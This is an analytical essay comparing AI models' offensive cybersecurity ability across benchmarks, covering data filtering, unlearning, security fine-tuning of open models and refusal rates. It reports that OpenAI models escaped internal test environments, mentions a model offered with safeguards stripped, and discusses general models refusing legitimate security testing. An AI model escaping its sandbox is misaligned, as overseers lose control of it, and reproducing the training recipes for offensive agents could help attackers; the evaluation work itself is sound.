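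The version of Mythos Preview that partners received in April 2026 had a score that the trend predicted for about November, seven months later. The 90% confidence interval is wide, at 3 to 13 months, which puts the predicted date between July 2026 and May 2027. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead of the trend, with an overlapping interval of 1 to 5 months.

Much of Mythos Preview's lead came from large gains on four tests: ExploitBench, ExploitGym, AISI's cyber ranges and Anthropic's SCONE-Bench. SCONE-Bench uses 405 smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency, and Mythos Preview exploited all of them. But real attackers had already exploited them all between 2020 and 2025, so the model's training data may have included accounts of those attacks. Epoch had to estimate what share of ExploitGym's flaws were exploitable, but found that any figure from 50% upwards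 made little difference.

The index measures how fast security skill rose, but explaining the rise also requires a measure of general capability. The blogger thezvi writes in *Opus 4.7 Part 1* that Mythos Preview was also above trend on Anthropic's own index of general capability, while Claude Opus 4.7 was almost exactly on trend. He thinks Mythos Preview's greater size explains its lead.

That gives some support to Anthropic, since the jump in security came with a jump in general ability, but the two jumps may differ in size. If Mythos Preview was also about seven months ahead in general ability, its security score needs no special explanation. If it was only one or two months ahead, either something else raised its security score or exploitation tests magnify small general gains, as in the calculation with 20 steps. The available figures don't give the general lead in months, so they don't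 show which of these is true.

### Models trained for software engineering

Zhuo and colleagues got a result that seems to contradict the idea that coding skill transfers to security. They tested SWE-agent-LM, a family of small open models that other researchers had fine-tuned for software engineering, on 323 capture-the-flag tasks. The 7-billion-parameter version solved none. The 32-billion-parameter version solved 12.7%, while Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a general-purpose model of the same size, solved 23.2%. Zhuo and colleagues conclude that the skills needed for debugging and completing code don't transfer to security.

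They blame overfitting, which happens when a model learns its training tasks so narrowly that it gets worse at others. When they read the smaller model's attempts, they found that it often couldn't follow basic instructions. Its failure therefore doesn't show that the training tasks teach nothing useful for other tasks.

The score breakdown fits this explanation better than it fits the broader conclusion. Across all 323 tasks, the larger software-engineering model solved 41 and the general model 75. Of the 34-task difference, 31 came from InterCode-CTF, a set of high-school-level exercises. On the 232 harder tasks, the software-engineering model solved 10 and the general model 13. If software-engineering models lacked some deep security skill, the difference might be expected mainly on the harder tasks, but the general model solved too few of those for a large difference to appear.

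The comparison with Qwen2.5-Instruct is also flawed because the SWE-agent-LM models were fine-tuned from Qwen2.5-Coder-Instruct, a version for programming. Some of the difference may therefore have existed before the software-engineering training began. The right baseline is Qwen2.5-Coder-Instruct.

Another result suggests that the damage from software-engineering training wasn't permanent. After Zhuo and colleagues gave the models the same security training, the 7-billion-parameter software-engineering model solved 16.7% of the tasks and its general counterpart solved 16.8%. At 32 billion parameters, the figures were 26.3% and 27.9%. The software-engineering training hadn't given the models an advantage either.

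The study is good evidence that narrow training on one kind of programming task can make a small model worse at security. It is much weaker evidence about models like Mythos Preview and Opus 5, which are far more capable and had broader training. Anthropic thinks general programming skill carried over to security, but learning to fix one kind of bug in one format doesn't necessarily make a model better at programming in general.

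### Filtering the data

Developers who wanted to keep a model from learning to attack software could start by removing security texts from its pretraining data. This would also be the best way to test whether general skill transfers to attacking software. A developer would train two models in the same way, except with security material removed from the data of one, and compare how well they exploit flaws in private software. If the filtered model did nearly as well as the other, general skill would be enough to carry out these attacks.

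Both models would need to be strong programmers, because if both failed at every exploit, the experiment could not show the filter's effect. The developer would also have to measure ordinary coding ability, since a filter that removed too many programming texts could weaken a model's attacks by making it a worse programmer. No developer appears to have published a controlled test like this on a leading model, so it is uncertain how well a capable model would attack software without training on security text.

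A filter would have to be very thorough. If a developer had a million pages of security text and removed 99% of them, 10,000 would remain. Zhuo and colleagues needed only 6,188 accounts of solved tasks to generate training sessions that noticeably improved small models. Pretraining would use such text in a much less concentrated way, but a few thousand pages that slip through a filter could still matter.

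Even perfect filtering might also do little good. A filtered model could lack information about published flaws and standard techniques, yet still detect that a program doesn't check the length of a caption. An agent with web access could also look up much of what the developer had removed.

### Unlearning and what it measures

Developers can also try to remove knowledge from a finished model through unlearning. They train the model further to make it worse at a chosen subject while trying to preserve everything else. WMDP, a 2024 benchmark, was an early attempt to measure this. Its cybersecurity part, WMDP-Cyber, consists of multiple-choice questions.

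If each question on a multiple-choice test of security knowledge has four options, a model that has lost all the relevant knowledge should score about 25% by guessing. But the test measures recall, so a low score does not show that the model is unable to exploit software. For example, a model that cannot pick out the definition of a buffer overflow might still be able to crash a photo viewer by trying longer and longer captions.

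Zhuo and colleagues also criticise multiple-choice security tests, including WMDP, because scores can change a lot with the format of the question and the questions have little to do with how people carry out real attacks. The CAIBench results support this criticism, since two models with almost equal knowledge scores differed widely on practical tasks. Removing some knowledge may therefore not remove much practical ability.

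A convincing test of unlearning would therefore check whether the model can produce a working exploit before and after the procedure, given real software, tools and plenty of time. It would also test whether the knowledge is gone or only harder to bring out, for example by seeing whether a little ordinary training restores it.

### The attempt to limit Claude Opus 4.7

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 to the public in April 2026, it said that during training it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce these capabilities", meaning that it tried to reduce the model's cyber skills more than its other skills. The announcement didn't explain the method, which could have involved the data, the rewards, some form of unlearning or a mixture.

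The scores before and after come mostly from Anthropic's own tests, as thezvi and Kami Labs' *Claude Opus 4.7 Benchmarks* report them.

| Test | What it measures | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| CyberGym | Crashing a program with a known flaw | 73.8% | 73.1% |
| Firefox test, partial success | Some control over the program | 22.8% | 45.2% |
| Firefox test, full success | A working exploit | 0.8% | 1.2% |
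| Terminal coding | General work with a command line | 65.4% | 69.4% |

Kami Labs thinks the small drop on CyberGym is almost certainly intentional. The numbers don't justify that much confidence. CyberGym has 1,507 tasks, and if the two models' results were independent, chance alone would produce a typical difference of about

√(2 × 0.74 × 0.26 ÷ 1,507) ≈ 0.016,

or 1.6 percentage points. Because both models attempted the same tasks, the real figure is probably somewhat lower, but a drop of 0.7 points is still well within what chance could produce.

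The Firefox test, by contrast, gave no sign that Opus 4.7 was weaker than Opus 4.6. Opus 4.7 gained partial control about twice as often. Its rate of full exploits rose only from 0.8% to 1.2%, or about one more success in 250 attempts, which is no real evidence of a change. The test measures exploitation rather than recall, so it is a better guide to what an attacker could do with the model.

Anthropic's attempt to reduce Opus 4.7's attack ability may still have worked. Opus 4.7 was a better programmer than Opus 4.6, and if general skill carries over to attacks, its security scores should have risen. Its flat score on CyberGym could therefore mean that the attempted reduction offset the gains from general improvement. To find out, Anthropic would have to compare Opus 4.7 with a version that had the same training but without the attempted reduction, because Opus 4.6 differs in other ways too.

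For the same reason, it is unclear whether the experiment weakened Opus 4.7's general coding ability. Anthropic reports a notable improvement in advanced software engineering, and the terminal score rose by four points, but the model might have improved more without the experiment.

Besides running the experiment, Anthropic released Opus 4.7 with filters that detect and block high-risk security requests. Security professionals could apply for access to do legitimate work. Anthropic reports that the next model, Opus 4.8, did somewhat better than Opus 4.7 on most of the company's security tests with safeguards off, and about equally well with them on.

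## What security training adds to small and open models

Most makers of security-specialised models start with a small open model, one whose weights anyone can download and train further. Small open models tend to be bad at attacks, so these makers try to add attack skills, whereas Anthropic tried to hold them back in a strong general-purpose model. Because the weights are open, outsiders can test the same model before and after security training to see what the training adds, which is rarely possible with a closed model.

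### Three training recipes

Continued pretraining on security text has three steps:

1. The developer collects documents such as advisories, manuals and research papers, and removes duplicates and junk.
2. The model trains on them by predicting the next token, as it did in its original pretraining.
3. The developer fine-tunes the model to answer questions, because a model fresh from pretraining only continues text.

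Security training mostly helps a small or open model recall facts and summarise advisories. But the advisories it trains on don't describe the failed attempts that come before a working exploit, so the model gets little practice at the later steps of an attack.

To fine-tune a model on questions and answers, developers turn documents into pairs, such as a security notice and the type of flaw it describes, then check the answers and train the model to give them. The model gets better at recalling and classifying, and at locating flaws if the questions include code. Each example ends after one answer, so the model doesn't learn what to do when its answer turns out to be wrong.

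A recorded attack session contains each command and the computer's response, so a session with 40 turns gives a model 40 examples of choosing a step based on what has happened so far. The developer can also let the model attempt exercises and use reinforcement learning to reward successful attempts. Both methods should help most with triggering a flaw, controlling its effects and chaining flaws together, because those steps depend on feedback.

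In *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) describe models with security pretraining as mature and widely available, but agents trained in security exercises as "underexplored". They think cyber ranges are well suited to training such agents, but training material is hard to find because people seldom publish the details of complex real attacks, and labelling vulnerabilities takes experts' time.

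### Foundation-Sec-8B and CyberPal 2.0

Cisco's Foundation-Sec-8B is the best-known model made by continued pretraining on security text. It has 8 billion parameters (weights) and is based on Meta's Llama 3.1, as indicated by the title of the *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Base-8B Technical Report* (2025). In *A Red Teaming Framework for Evaluating Robustness of AI-enabled Security Orchestration, Automation*, Shaikh, Bastian and Shah (2026) write that its training text included threat intelligence and material from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, and that it performs strongly on security reasoning tasks for its size. Cisco hasn't released the training text, so outsiders can't check whether it overlaps with the tests used to evaluate the model.

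CyberPal 2.0 is a family of models with 4 to 20 billion parameters, fine-tuned on questions and answers. Its developers rewrote the training examples in fixed formats, had experts enrich them and grounded the answers in several steps. *Toward Cybersecurity-Expert Small Language Models* (2025) reports average gains of 7–14% over strong open models and attributes them mainly to data quality. On the main threat-intelligence tasks, the 20-billion-parameter model beat OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3-mini, and the 4-billion-parameter model came second.

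One of these tasks, as Shaikh and colleagues describe it, is linking vulnerabilities to weaknesses, and CyberPal matched or beat GPT-4o at it. For example, given a notice that a long caption can corrupt the photo viewer's memory, a model should answer "buffer overflow", which it can do without opening the viewer. CyberPal's developers also say they avoided training offensive capabilities, so its scores are good evidence that a small model can learn to classify flaws but hardly any evidence about whether it can carry out attacks.

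CyberPal's developers also found that fine-tuning improved a model fresh from pretraining 2.7 times as much as it improved one that already followed instructions. The fresh model probably started lower and had more room to improve, so its larger gain doesn't mean it ended up better.

### Security models in a simulated network

Shaikh and colleagues tested whether security training helps a model carry out an attack. Their models included Foundation-Sec-8B and DeepHat-7B. DeepHat is the successor to WhiteRabbitNeo, a family of models meant for both attack and defence. Each model attacked a simulated company network protected by five automated defenders. The model could make up to 500 moves of ten kinds, such as scanning a machine, exploiting a service or gaining higher privileges. An episode counted as a success if the model took over at least one machine through its own exploitation.

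| Model | Type | Successful episodes, out of 200 | Attack moves in all episodes |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| QwQ-32B | General, trained for reasoning | 60 (30%) | 266 |
| DeepSeek-R1-14B | General, trained for reasoning | 26 (13%) | 290 |
| Foundation-Sec-8B | Security-specialised | 13 (6.5%) | 21,746 |
| DeepHat-7B | Security-specialised | 8 (4%) | 9,741 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | General | 7 (3.5%) | 2,490 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | General | 2 (1%) | 1,103 |

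All the other models scored zero. Shaikh and colleagues conclude that strategic reasoning matters more than specialisation, though they acknowledge that the reasoning models were also among the largest.

A comparison at equal size is kinder to security training. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Meta's own general version of the model that Cisco started from, never succeeded, while Foundation-Sec-8B did so 13 times. If the two were equally good, the chance that all 13 successes would go to Foundation-Sec would be less than

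0.5¹³ ≈ 0.0001.

So the difference is real, although the two models' later training differed in other ways too. RedSage-8B, another security model, also scored zero.

Security training may have made Foundation-Sec-8B much readier to attack without making it good at choosing when and where. The model made about 1,670 attack moves for each successful episode, while QwQ-32B made between four and five. Qwen3-8B, a general-purpose model, explored the network but never tried to exploit anything. The simulator carried out each exploit once a model had chosen it, so the test measures planning, not whether these models could write an exploit.

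Practice in the simulator helped far more than security knowledge did. Shaikh and colleagues left the language models unchanged but added a separate controller, trained by reinforcement learning to turn a model's plans into moves. With the controller, Qwen3-1.7B's score rose from 1% to 100% and Foundation-Sec-8B's from 6.5% to 94%. These scores are weak evidence of how the systems would perform on other networks, because the controller trained in the same simulator where it was tested. The controller also had a filter that removed impossible moves.

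### Cyber-Zero's imagined computers

Recording real attack sessions requires working exercises, but many competitions take theirs down afterwards. Competitors' written accounts survive, and Zhuo and colleagues used them in Cyber-Zero to produce sessions without running any of the targets:

1. They collected accounts of solved capture-the-flag tasks, leaving out the competitions that their tests draw on.
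2. DeepSeek-V3-0324, a general open model, filled in missing details such as the task description.
3. One copy of DeepSeek played the competitor. It saw the task but neither the account nor the answer.
4. Another copy played the computer. It had both, and made up a plausible response to each command.
5. If the competitor kept making mistakes, the pretend computer could add a short hint.
6. Zhuo and colleagues kept the sessions that ended with the right answer and passed checks of their format and consistency.

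They made three sessions from each account so that the training data would include different routes to the same answer, as well as failed attempts and repairs. They then fine-tuned several models on 9,464 sessions. Nobody ran the commands, so some of the responses may be wrong. The responses also contain hints that a real computer wouldn't give.

The training still helped on real exercises. The table gives the results for Qwen3-32B, a general open model, with one attempt at each task.

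| Test | Level | Tasks | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| InterCode-CTF | High school | 91 | 65.9% | 82.4% |
| NYU CTF Bench | University | 192 | 4.7% | 13.5% |
| Cybench | Professional | 40 | 5.0% | 17.5% |
| All three | | 323 | 22.0% | 33.4% |

The trained model solved 37 more tasks, 15 of them at high-school level. On Cybench, which uses professional-level tasks, training raised its score from two tasks to seven, and the trained 14-billion-parameter model solved eight. These counts are too small to show reliably how much the training helps with hard problems.

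Zhuo and colleagues compare the trained model with the general models of 2025. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 37.2% of the tasks and Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 43.3%. They describe their model as comparable to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, although the latter solved about 12 more tasks, and stress that theirs is much cheaper to run. Their model soon fell further behind the best general model, which had reached 82% on Cybench by November 2025, though in a different harness.

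The trained model also performed about as well as DeepSeek-V3-0324, which had generated its training data. The method may therefore be a way to transfer a larger model's behaviour to a smaller one. That is useful to anyone who wants a cheap model, but this result doesn't show that the method can make a model better than the one that generated its training data.

Some of the gain probably came from learning to operate the test harness rather than from learning security, because the sessions used the same format as the harness. This probably helps explain why the small software-engineering model, which couldn't follow basic instructions beforehand, gained over three times as many points as Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct.

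But learning the format can't be the whole explanation. When Zhuo and colleagues trained the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 on only a tenth of the challenges, which should be plenty for learning a format, it scored 58.2% on InterCode-CTF, slightly below its 60.4% without training. When they trained it on all the challenges, it scored 73.6%. The variety of the security problems seems to have mattered, although the smaller set also meant less training overall. A better control would train the same model on the same number of sessions of ordinary computer work in the same harness.

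### OpenAI's attempt with gpt-oss

Security training added much less to a stronger open model. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI's researchers trained gpt-oss-120b on capture-the-flag tasks with reinforcement learning before its 2025 release, to find out how dangerous someone else could make it. Its score on professional-level tasks rose slightly, but by less than the measurement uncertainty. No version did better than OpenAI's general-purpose o3, and the other training and sampling methods the researchers tried added at most four percentage points.

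Without hints, every model, including o3, scored 0% on simulated networks. The networks were too hard for all of them, so this result can't show whether the training helped.

The training did so little because most of the failures had nothing to do with security. The model wasted time on slow commands, mishandled its tools, or gave up on a promising approach too soon. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively to work as an agent, so further practice on security tasks could improve it only a little. Qwen3-32B probably had more to gain from Cyber-Zero because it had less of this training to begin with. Removing refusals didn't help either, because the original model never refused these tasks.

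OpenAI wanted to release the model, so it had an interest in a reassuring result. According to its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the specially trained version stayed below "High" cyber risk on the company's scale. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data were limited and contained no real zero-days, and that a better harness might have raised the scores. Training might also add more with a richer set of exercises or a stronger starting model, such as those behind OpenAI's closed Cyber models.

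### Open models without security training

General open models have improved without specific training in attacks. In 2025, the security company Forescout tested 50 commercial, open and underground models (those advertised to criminals). Of these, 55% failed at basic vulnerability research and 93% at developing exploits. The few that contributed to a working exploit needed human guidance.

In 2026, Forescout tested eight newer commercial and open models and no underground ones. All eight found the flaws in two short pieces of code, and four wrote a working exploit for a simple program by themselves. Only Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5, an open model, also wrote a harder one. OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex refused both exploit tasks.

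The improvement looks larger than it was. Forescout picked the eight newer models partly because they or their predecessors had done well. It also let them work as agents, whereas the 2025 models could only give instructions to a researcher. The exploit tasks came from a public set of exercises, which the newer models may have seen in training.

Forescout then tested the models on OpenNDS, which runs the login pages of public Wi-Fi networks. Kimi K2.5, which had passed every earlier task, reported only false alarms in all five runs. DeepSeek V3.2 found a real flaw in one run, although it had failed the simple exploit. Claude Opus 4.6 found serious flaws in three runs, including one flaw that Forescout's analysts had missed. Short exercises are evidently a poor guide to how an open model will do on real software.

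The underground models did badly in 2025, and Forescout reports that criminals have largely abandoned them for commercial and ordinary open models. Sellers still advertise one, Xanthorox, at $8,000 a year for the version with coding tools. Forescout declined to buy it because of the price and the lack of reviews, so its skill is unknown. Earlier research suggested that it was Google's Gemini with the safeguards bypassed. If so, buyers aren't paying for security training. Removing refusals also doesn't give a model skills it lacks, and an openly available "uncensored" DeepSeek model failed all the tasks it attempted in 2025.

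AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* matches a new open model with the closed model that performs about as well, then counts the months between their releases. It found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, two leading open models of 2026, were 4 to 7 months behind closed models, whereas open models had been 6 to 10 months behind for most of 2025.

The estimate combines two kinds of test. On 70 short security tasks, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, and V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, released five months earlier. On a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to take over, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a lag of just under seven months. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't a leading cyber model even at release, so V4-Pro's lag on long attacks was probably more than seven months.

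AISI thinks it may have slightly underestimated the open models because it didn't try to maximise their performance. But the closed models that the open models matched came out before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which made some of the largest jumps AISI has seen. Open models would have to make a similar jump to stay within seven months of closed ones, and AISI doesn't claim to know whether they will.

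These results set a high standard for security training. If a specialised model takes half a year to build, a general open model may improve just as much in that time.

### The case for vertical models

Dahiya and colleagues at the company SuperIntel argue that security needs "vertical" models, built for a single field, as they believe programming and finance do. In their view, general models raise too many false alarms, refuse legitimate work and lack a professional tester's method. They partly blame the training data. Public accounts of attacks usually leave out the many failed attempts, so models have little chance to learn to recognise a dead end.

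SuperIntel trained an open model with 80 billion parameters on tens of thousands of generated examples of attack and defence. The model has two versions, one that looks for flaws cautiously and one meant for attacks. The cautious version had the best overall score in SuperIntel's test of 150 code samples, catching 66 of the 78 real flaws and raising false alarms on 7 of the 72 harmless samples. OpenAI's Codex 5.3 caught 64 flaws and raised 11 false alarms.

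These numbers are too close to establish that specialisation beat the best general model. With 72 harmless samples, chance alone typically produces a difference in false-alarm rates of about

√(0.097 × 0.903 ÷ 72 + 0.153 × 0.847 ÷ 72) ≈ 0.055,

or 5.5 percentage points, and the observed difference was 5.6. The comparison also leaves out the open model as it was before SuperIntel trained it, so readers can't tell how much the training added. And in a large program with few real flaws, even a 9.7% false-alarm rate would produce mostly false warnings.

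The other main evidence, from attacks on five web applications with 118 known flaws, supports a different conclusion. All runs in this table used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

| Approach | Flaws found | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| Simple instructions | 17 | 14% |
| With added security tools | 36 | 31% |
| With tools and a professional testing method | 83 | 70% |
| With a fixed procedure that checks each finding | 68 | 58% |

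(Dahiya and colleagues' summary gives lower figures for the first two rows, 4–8% and 10–19%, which don't match their own counts.) The large gain came from the method SuperIntel built around a general-purpose model, without security training. SuperIntel says its own models find about as many flaws with the fixed procedure, but this supports the procedure. Its training examples also came partly from "benchmark targets", so its attack model may have been trained on applications like those in the test.

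The complaint about refusals is stronger. GPT-5.4 refused legitimate testing in two or three runs out of five and couldn't complete the longer procedure, whereas SuperIntel's attack model could. A professional tester has good reason to prefer a weaker model that completes the test. But a cyber-permissive version of a general model would solve the same problem, if the tester can get access.

### When a small specialised model is the better choice

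Small specialised models are most useful for narrow, repetitive tasks with answers that are easy to check, such as sorting thousands of advisories by type of flaw. CyberPal's results suggest that a model with 4 billion parameters can do this kind of work well. A company that needs only this kind of work would not benefit from a model that can also exploit browser vulnerabilities.

Whether the training pays for itself depends on the amount of work. The company breaks even when the number of items processed equals the up-front cost divided by the saving per item. If building and testing the specialised model costs $60,000 and it saves 1.5 cents per advisory, the company has to process four million advisories, which takes 400 days at 10,000 a day. By then a cheaper general model may be available.

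Cheap general models weaken the argument that specialised models are worth training because they cost less to run. AISI estimates that a long run on its simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so a specialised model has to be cheaper or better than DeepSeek as well as Claude.

Privacy can matter more than price. A bank may not want to send its source code or records of a break-in to an outside company. With an open model, it can keep that data on its own computers, and nobody can change or withdraw the model later. General open models offer this too, but the largest need a lot of expensive hardware, while Foundation-Sec-8B fits on a single high-end graphics processor. SuperIntel's cautious model also runs on one. It took 2.3 seconds per code sample, compared with 22 for Codex 5.3 over the internet.

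The evidence favours a stronger general model for writing exploits or carrying out long attacks, provided it doesn't refuse. An organisation can also use both kinds of model, as Forescout suggests, and choose between them based on each task's difficulty and cost.

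## Security-trained frontier models against their general versions

OpenAI's security training did little for gpt-oss, but it may do more for the company's strongest models. OpenAI offers several of these in a general version and a Cyber version, which has further training on security work. Both start from the same base model, so comparing them is the nearest thing to a controlled experiment on frontier models. But OpenAI usually also trains the Cyber version to refuse less, so a higher score can come from greater skill or just from agreeing to more tasks.

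The early Cyber models seem to have differed from the general versions mainly in refusing fewer requests. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that GPT-5.4-Cyber, released in April 2026, could analyse compiled programs without their source code. This may have been a new skill, or GPT-5.4 may already have had it but tended to refuse such requests. The May preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber was mainly meant to reduce unnecessary refusals, according to The Decoder, and OpenAI calls it "permissive-only". The full version replaced it in June.

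### The scores of each pair

OpenAI produced all the scores in this table. The scores for the GPT-5.5 pair come from Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark*. SEC-bench Pro tests longer vulnerability tasks. The web test measures recall, which is the share of the flaws in a set of websites that the model finds. Its scores come from ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026).

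| Pair | Test | General version | Cyber version | Gain in points | Relative gain | Failures removed |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5-Cyber | CyberGym | 81.8% | 85.6% | 3.8 | 5% | 21% |
| | ExploitGym | 25.95% | 39.5% | 13.6 | 52% | 18% |
| | SEC-bench Pro | 63.1% | 69.8% | 6.7 | 11% | 18% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6-Cyber | ExploitGym | 30.3% | 32.1% | 1.8 | 6% | 3% |
| GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Cyber | ExploitGym | 42.4% | 48.5% | 6.1 | 14% | 11% |
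| | Web penetration test | 32% | 40.3% | 8.3 | 26% | 12% |

The relative gain is the gain divided by the general version's score. The last column shows the gain divided by the general version's failures. If the general version fails 20 tasks out of 100 and the security-trained version fails 15, training has removed a quarter of the failures.

Security training removed about a fifth of GPT-5.5's failures on each of the three tests. Some of the tasks are probably impossible. If 5% of CyberGym's tasks and 35% of ExploitGym's are, in line with Epoch AI's estimates, the training removed about 29% of the avoidable failures on CyberGym, where the model only has to crash a program, and 35% on ExploitGym. So it may have helped slightly more with exploits than with crashes. The relative gain was about ten times as large for exploits, but this overstates the difference because GPT-5.5 already solved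 most of CyberGym and had little room to improve there.

The gain for GPT-5.6-Cyber is too small to be sure of. If OpenAI ran each model once on all 898 ExploitGym tasks and the results were independent, chance alone would typically produce a difference of

√(0.303 × 0.697 ÷ 898 + 0.321 × 0.679 ÷ 898) ≈ 0.022,

or 2.2 points, which is more than the 1.8 points between the two models. GPT-6 Cyber's lead of 6.1 points is over two and a half times the typical chance difference, so it is probably real.

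GPT-5.6-Cyber also did worse than Sol on some tests. OpenAI compared the two on four kinds of work:

- On ExploitGym, the Cyber version did better.
- When asked to find unknown flaws in current open-source software, exploit them for the greatest possible effect and judge their severity, the Cyber version did better again.
- When asked to find flaws and write them up in detailed reports, Sol did better. OpenAI thinks this is because the Cyber version sometimes writes shorter reports.
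- On ExploitBench, Sol did better under the standard turn limit.

Refusals can't easily explain Sol's wins, because the Cyber version refuses less. Security training evidently doesn't improve every security skill, and it can make a model worse at some of them. OpenAI recommends that most defenders start with the general model.

### Why the newer model has the lower score

GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 39.5% on ExploitGym in June, and its successor, GPT-5.6-Cyber, has a reported score of 32.1%. But OpenAI said in August that the newer model scored higher than the older one on this test.

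The likely explanation is that OpenAI changed the test. A footnote to the August announcement says all its ExploitGym runs used a "new internal implementation" in isolated environments with strict monitoring. The Vanguard USA reports that OpenAI's models had escaped from internal test environments over the summer, which would be a good reason to isolate them better. Isolation might have lowered scores, for instance by stopping models from looking up published exploits.

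OpenAI's own ranking gives a rough idea of how much the change of test affected scores. If 32.1% comes from the new implementation, GPT-5.5-Cyber must have scored less than that on it. The change would then have lowered its score by at least 7.4 points, more than GPT-6 Cyber's lead over Astra. Comparing the published scores of the June and August models would suggest that OpenAI had made its security model worse.

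OpenAI's June score for GPT-5.5 is also higher than the one reported by ExploitGym's creators, Wang, Schiller and colleagues. OpenAI's 25.95% is 233 of the 898 tasks, while they credited the same model with 120, or 210 if any route to the secret counts. OpenAI may have counted any route, or it may have used a better harness or a larger budget. If it counted any route, some of GPT-5.5-Cyber's large gain could come from getting better at finding an easier flaw near the intended one.

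This doesn't undermine the comparison within the GPT-5.5 pair, since OpenAI announced both scores together and presumably tested both models in the same way. Comparisons within the other two ExploitGym pairs are less reliable, because OpenAI published the scores for Sol and Astra in September, while those for their Cyber versions come from Help Net Security's report on the November launch of GPT-6 Cyber. OpenAI probably used the new implementation for all four models, and The Insider's *OpenAI выпустила ИИ-модель для кибербезопасности GPT-6 Cyber* lists the scores of Astra and the two Cyber models side by side, but even small changes in the settings could affect a gap as narrow as 1.8 points.

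### Does the next general model catch up?

GPT-6 Astra, a general model, scored 42.4% on ExploitGym, about ten points more than the security-trained GPT-5.6-Cyber. OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6-Cyber on August 10 and began releasing Astra on September 3, so the Cyber model led OpenAI's general models on this test for less than a month.

The same thing seems to have happened a generation earlier. GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 69.8% on SEC-bench Pro, and Sol, the next general model, scored 79.1%. These scores come from different announcements, so the settings may differ. But OpenAI also tested both models for a single announcement and found that Sol beat GPT-5.5-Cyber at finding flaws and writing reports.

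On both benchmarks, moving to a new general model helped about twice as much as security training did:

| Test | Gain from the next general model | Gain from security training |
|---|---:|---:|
| SEC-bench Pro | 16.0 points (GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol) | 6.7 points (GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.5-Cyber) |
| ExploitGym | 12.1 points (GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra) | 6.1 points (GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6 Cyber) |

ETV Bharat reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-6 Cyber achieved a 51% relative improvement over GPT-5.6-Cyber on ExploitGym, a rise of 16.4 points. Astra had already gained 10.3 of those points before any extra security training, so that training accounts for at most the other 6.1, or a little over a third of the rise.

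Some of the general improvement may come from security tasks in Astra's training. The pairs measure what additional security training adds to a model that may already have had some.

Google's results are a counterexample. Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber is a security version of Gemini 3.5 Flash, a fast and relatively cheap model. Google's Big Sleep team, which looks for flaws in real software, built a test based on complex programs such as Chrome and Safari. According to Build Fast with AI, a blog reporting Google's results, the Cyber version did much better on this test than both 3.5 Flash and the newer general model, 3.6 Flash. A specialised model can stay ahead for longer if the next general model is only a small improvement, as the version numbers suggest here.

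Even after a general model catches up in skill, the specialised model may be the only one that will carry out offensive tasks. Astra was better at writing exploits in September, but its public version refused to write them.

### What refusals do to a score

A locksmith who turns away half of his customers will open at most half of the locks people bring him, however skilled he is. Refusals affect a model's score in the same way:

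score = (1 − r) × s,

where r is the share of tasks the model refuses and s is its success rate on the tasks it attempts. Two models with the same s can have very different scores.

It doesn't take many refusals to produce gaps like those in the OpenAI pairs. Suppose Astra were exactly as skilled as GPT-6 Cyber. It would still score 42.4% on ExploitGym, instead of 48.5%, if it refused

1 − 42.4 ÷ 48.5 ≈ 13%

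of the tasks. Refusing 21% would explain the whole gap on the web penetration test. OpenAI tested Astra on ExploitGym without its production safeguards, but refusals learned in training may have remained.

In the most extreme case, the general model's score doesn't measure its skill at all, because the model refused every task. GPT-6 Cyber completed 95% of the tasks in RemoteExploitBench, an OpenAI test, and failed only one, so the test must have about 20 tasks. Astra refused all of them, even without the outside filters. It very likely has some skill at these tasks, since it had already broken into a hardened browser for OpenAI's experts, and it could even be better at them than GPT-6 Cyber.

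OpenAI's test of advanced security requests measures willingness directly. GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0% of the requests, the older GPT-5.5-Cyber completed 57.3%, and Sol completed no more than 2.0%. Security researchers had complained that GPT-5.5-Cyber persistently refused requests. For example, GPT-5.6-Cyber was the only model OpenAI tried that agreed to make a Mac tool that would bypass a permission prompt and decrypt the Chrome browser's cookies.

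These rates don't measure how often a model refuses benchmark tasks. Without the filters, Sol completed 2.0% of the advanced requests, but it solved 30.3% of ExploitGym, so it must have attempted at least that share of the tasks. A model may refuse far less often when the target is obviously an exercise than when someone asks for help attacking what looks like a working system. OpenAI may also have run the benchmark on a version of Sol that refuses less.

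Willingness also changed much more than skill. GPT-5.6-Cyber completed a share of requests more than 90 points higher than Sol's, but its ExploitGym score was less than two points higher. If Sol had been refusing many ExploitGym tasks that it could solve, removing those refusals should have raised the score much more. So Sol probably refused few tasks that it could solve, and security training probably added little to its skill at this kind of exploit.

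Whether a request is allowed depends on the user as well as the model. In OpenAI's example of how its access levels work, someone asks the default GPT-5.5 for a proof of concept for a published flaw, and a filter flags the chat and directs the user to an access programme. OpenAI also trained Astra so that the company can make the model refuse more requests from users it has flagged as high-risk. Two people who send Astra the same request may therefore get different answers from the same weights.

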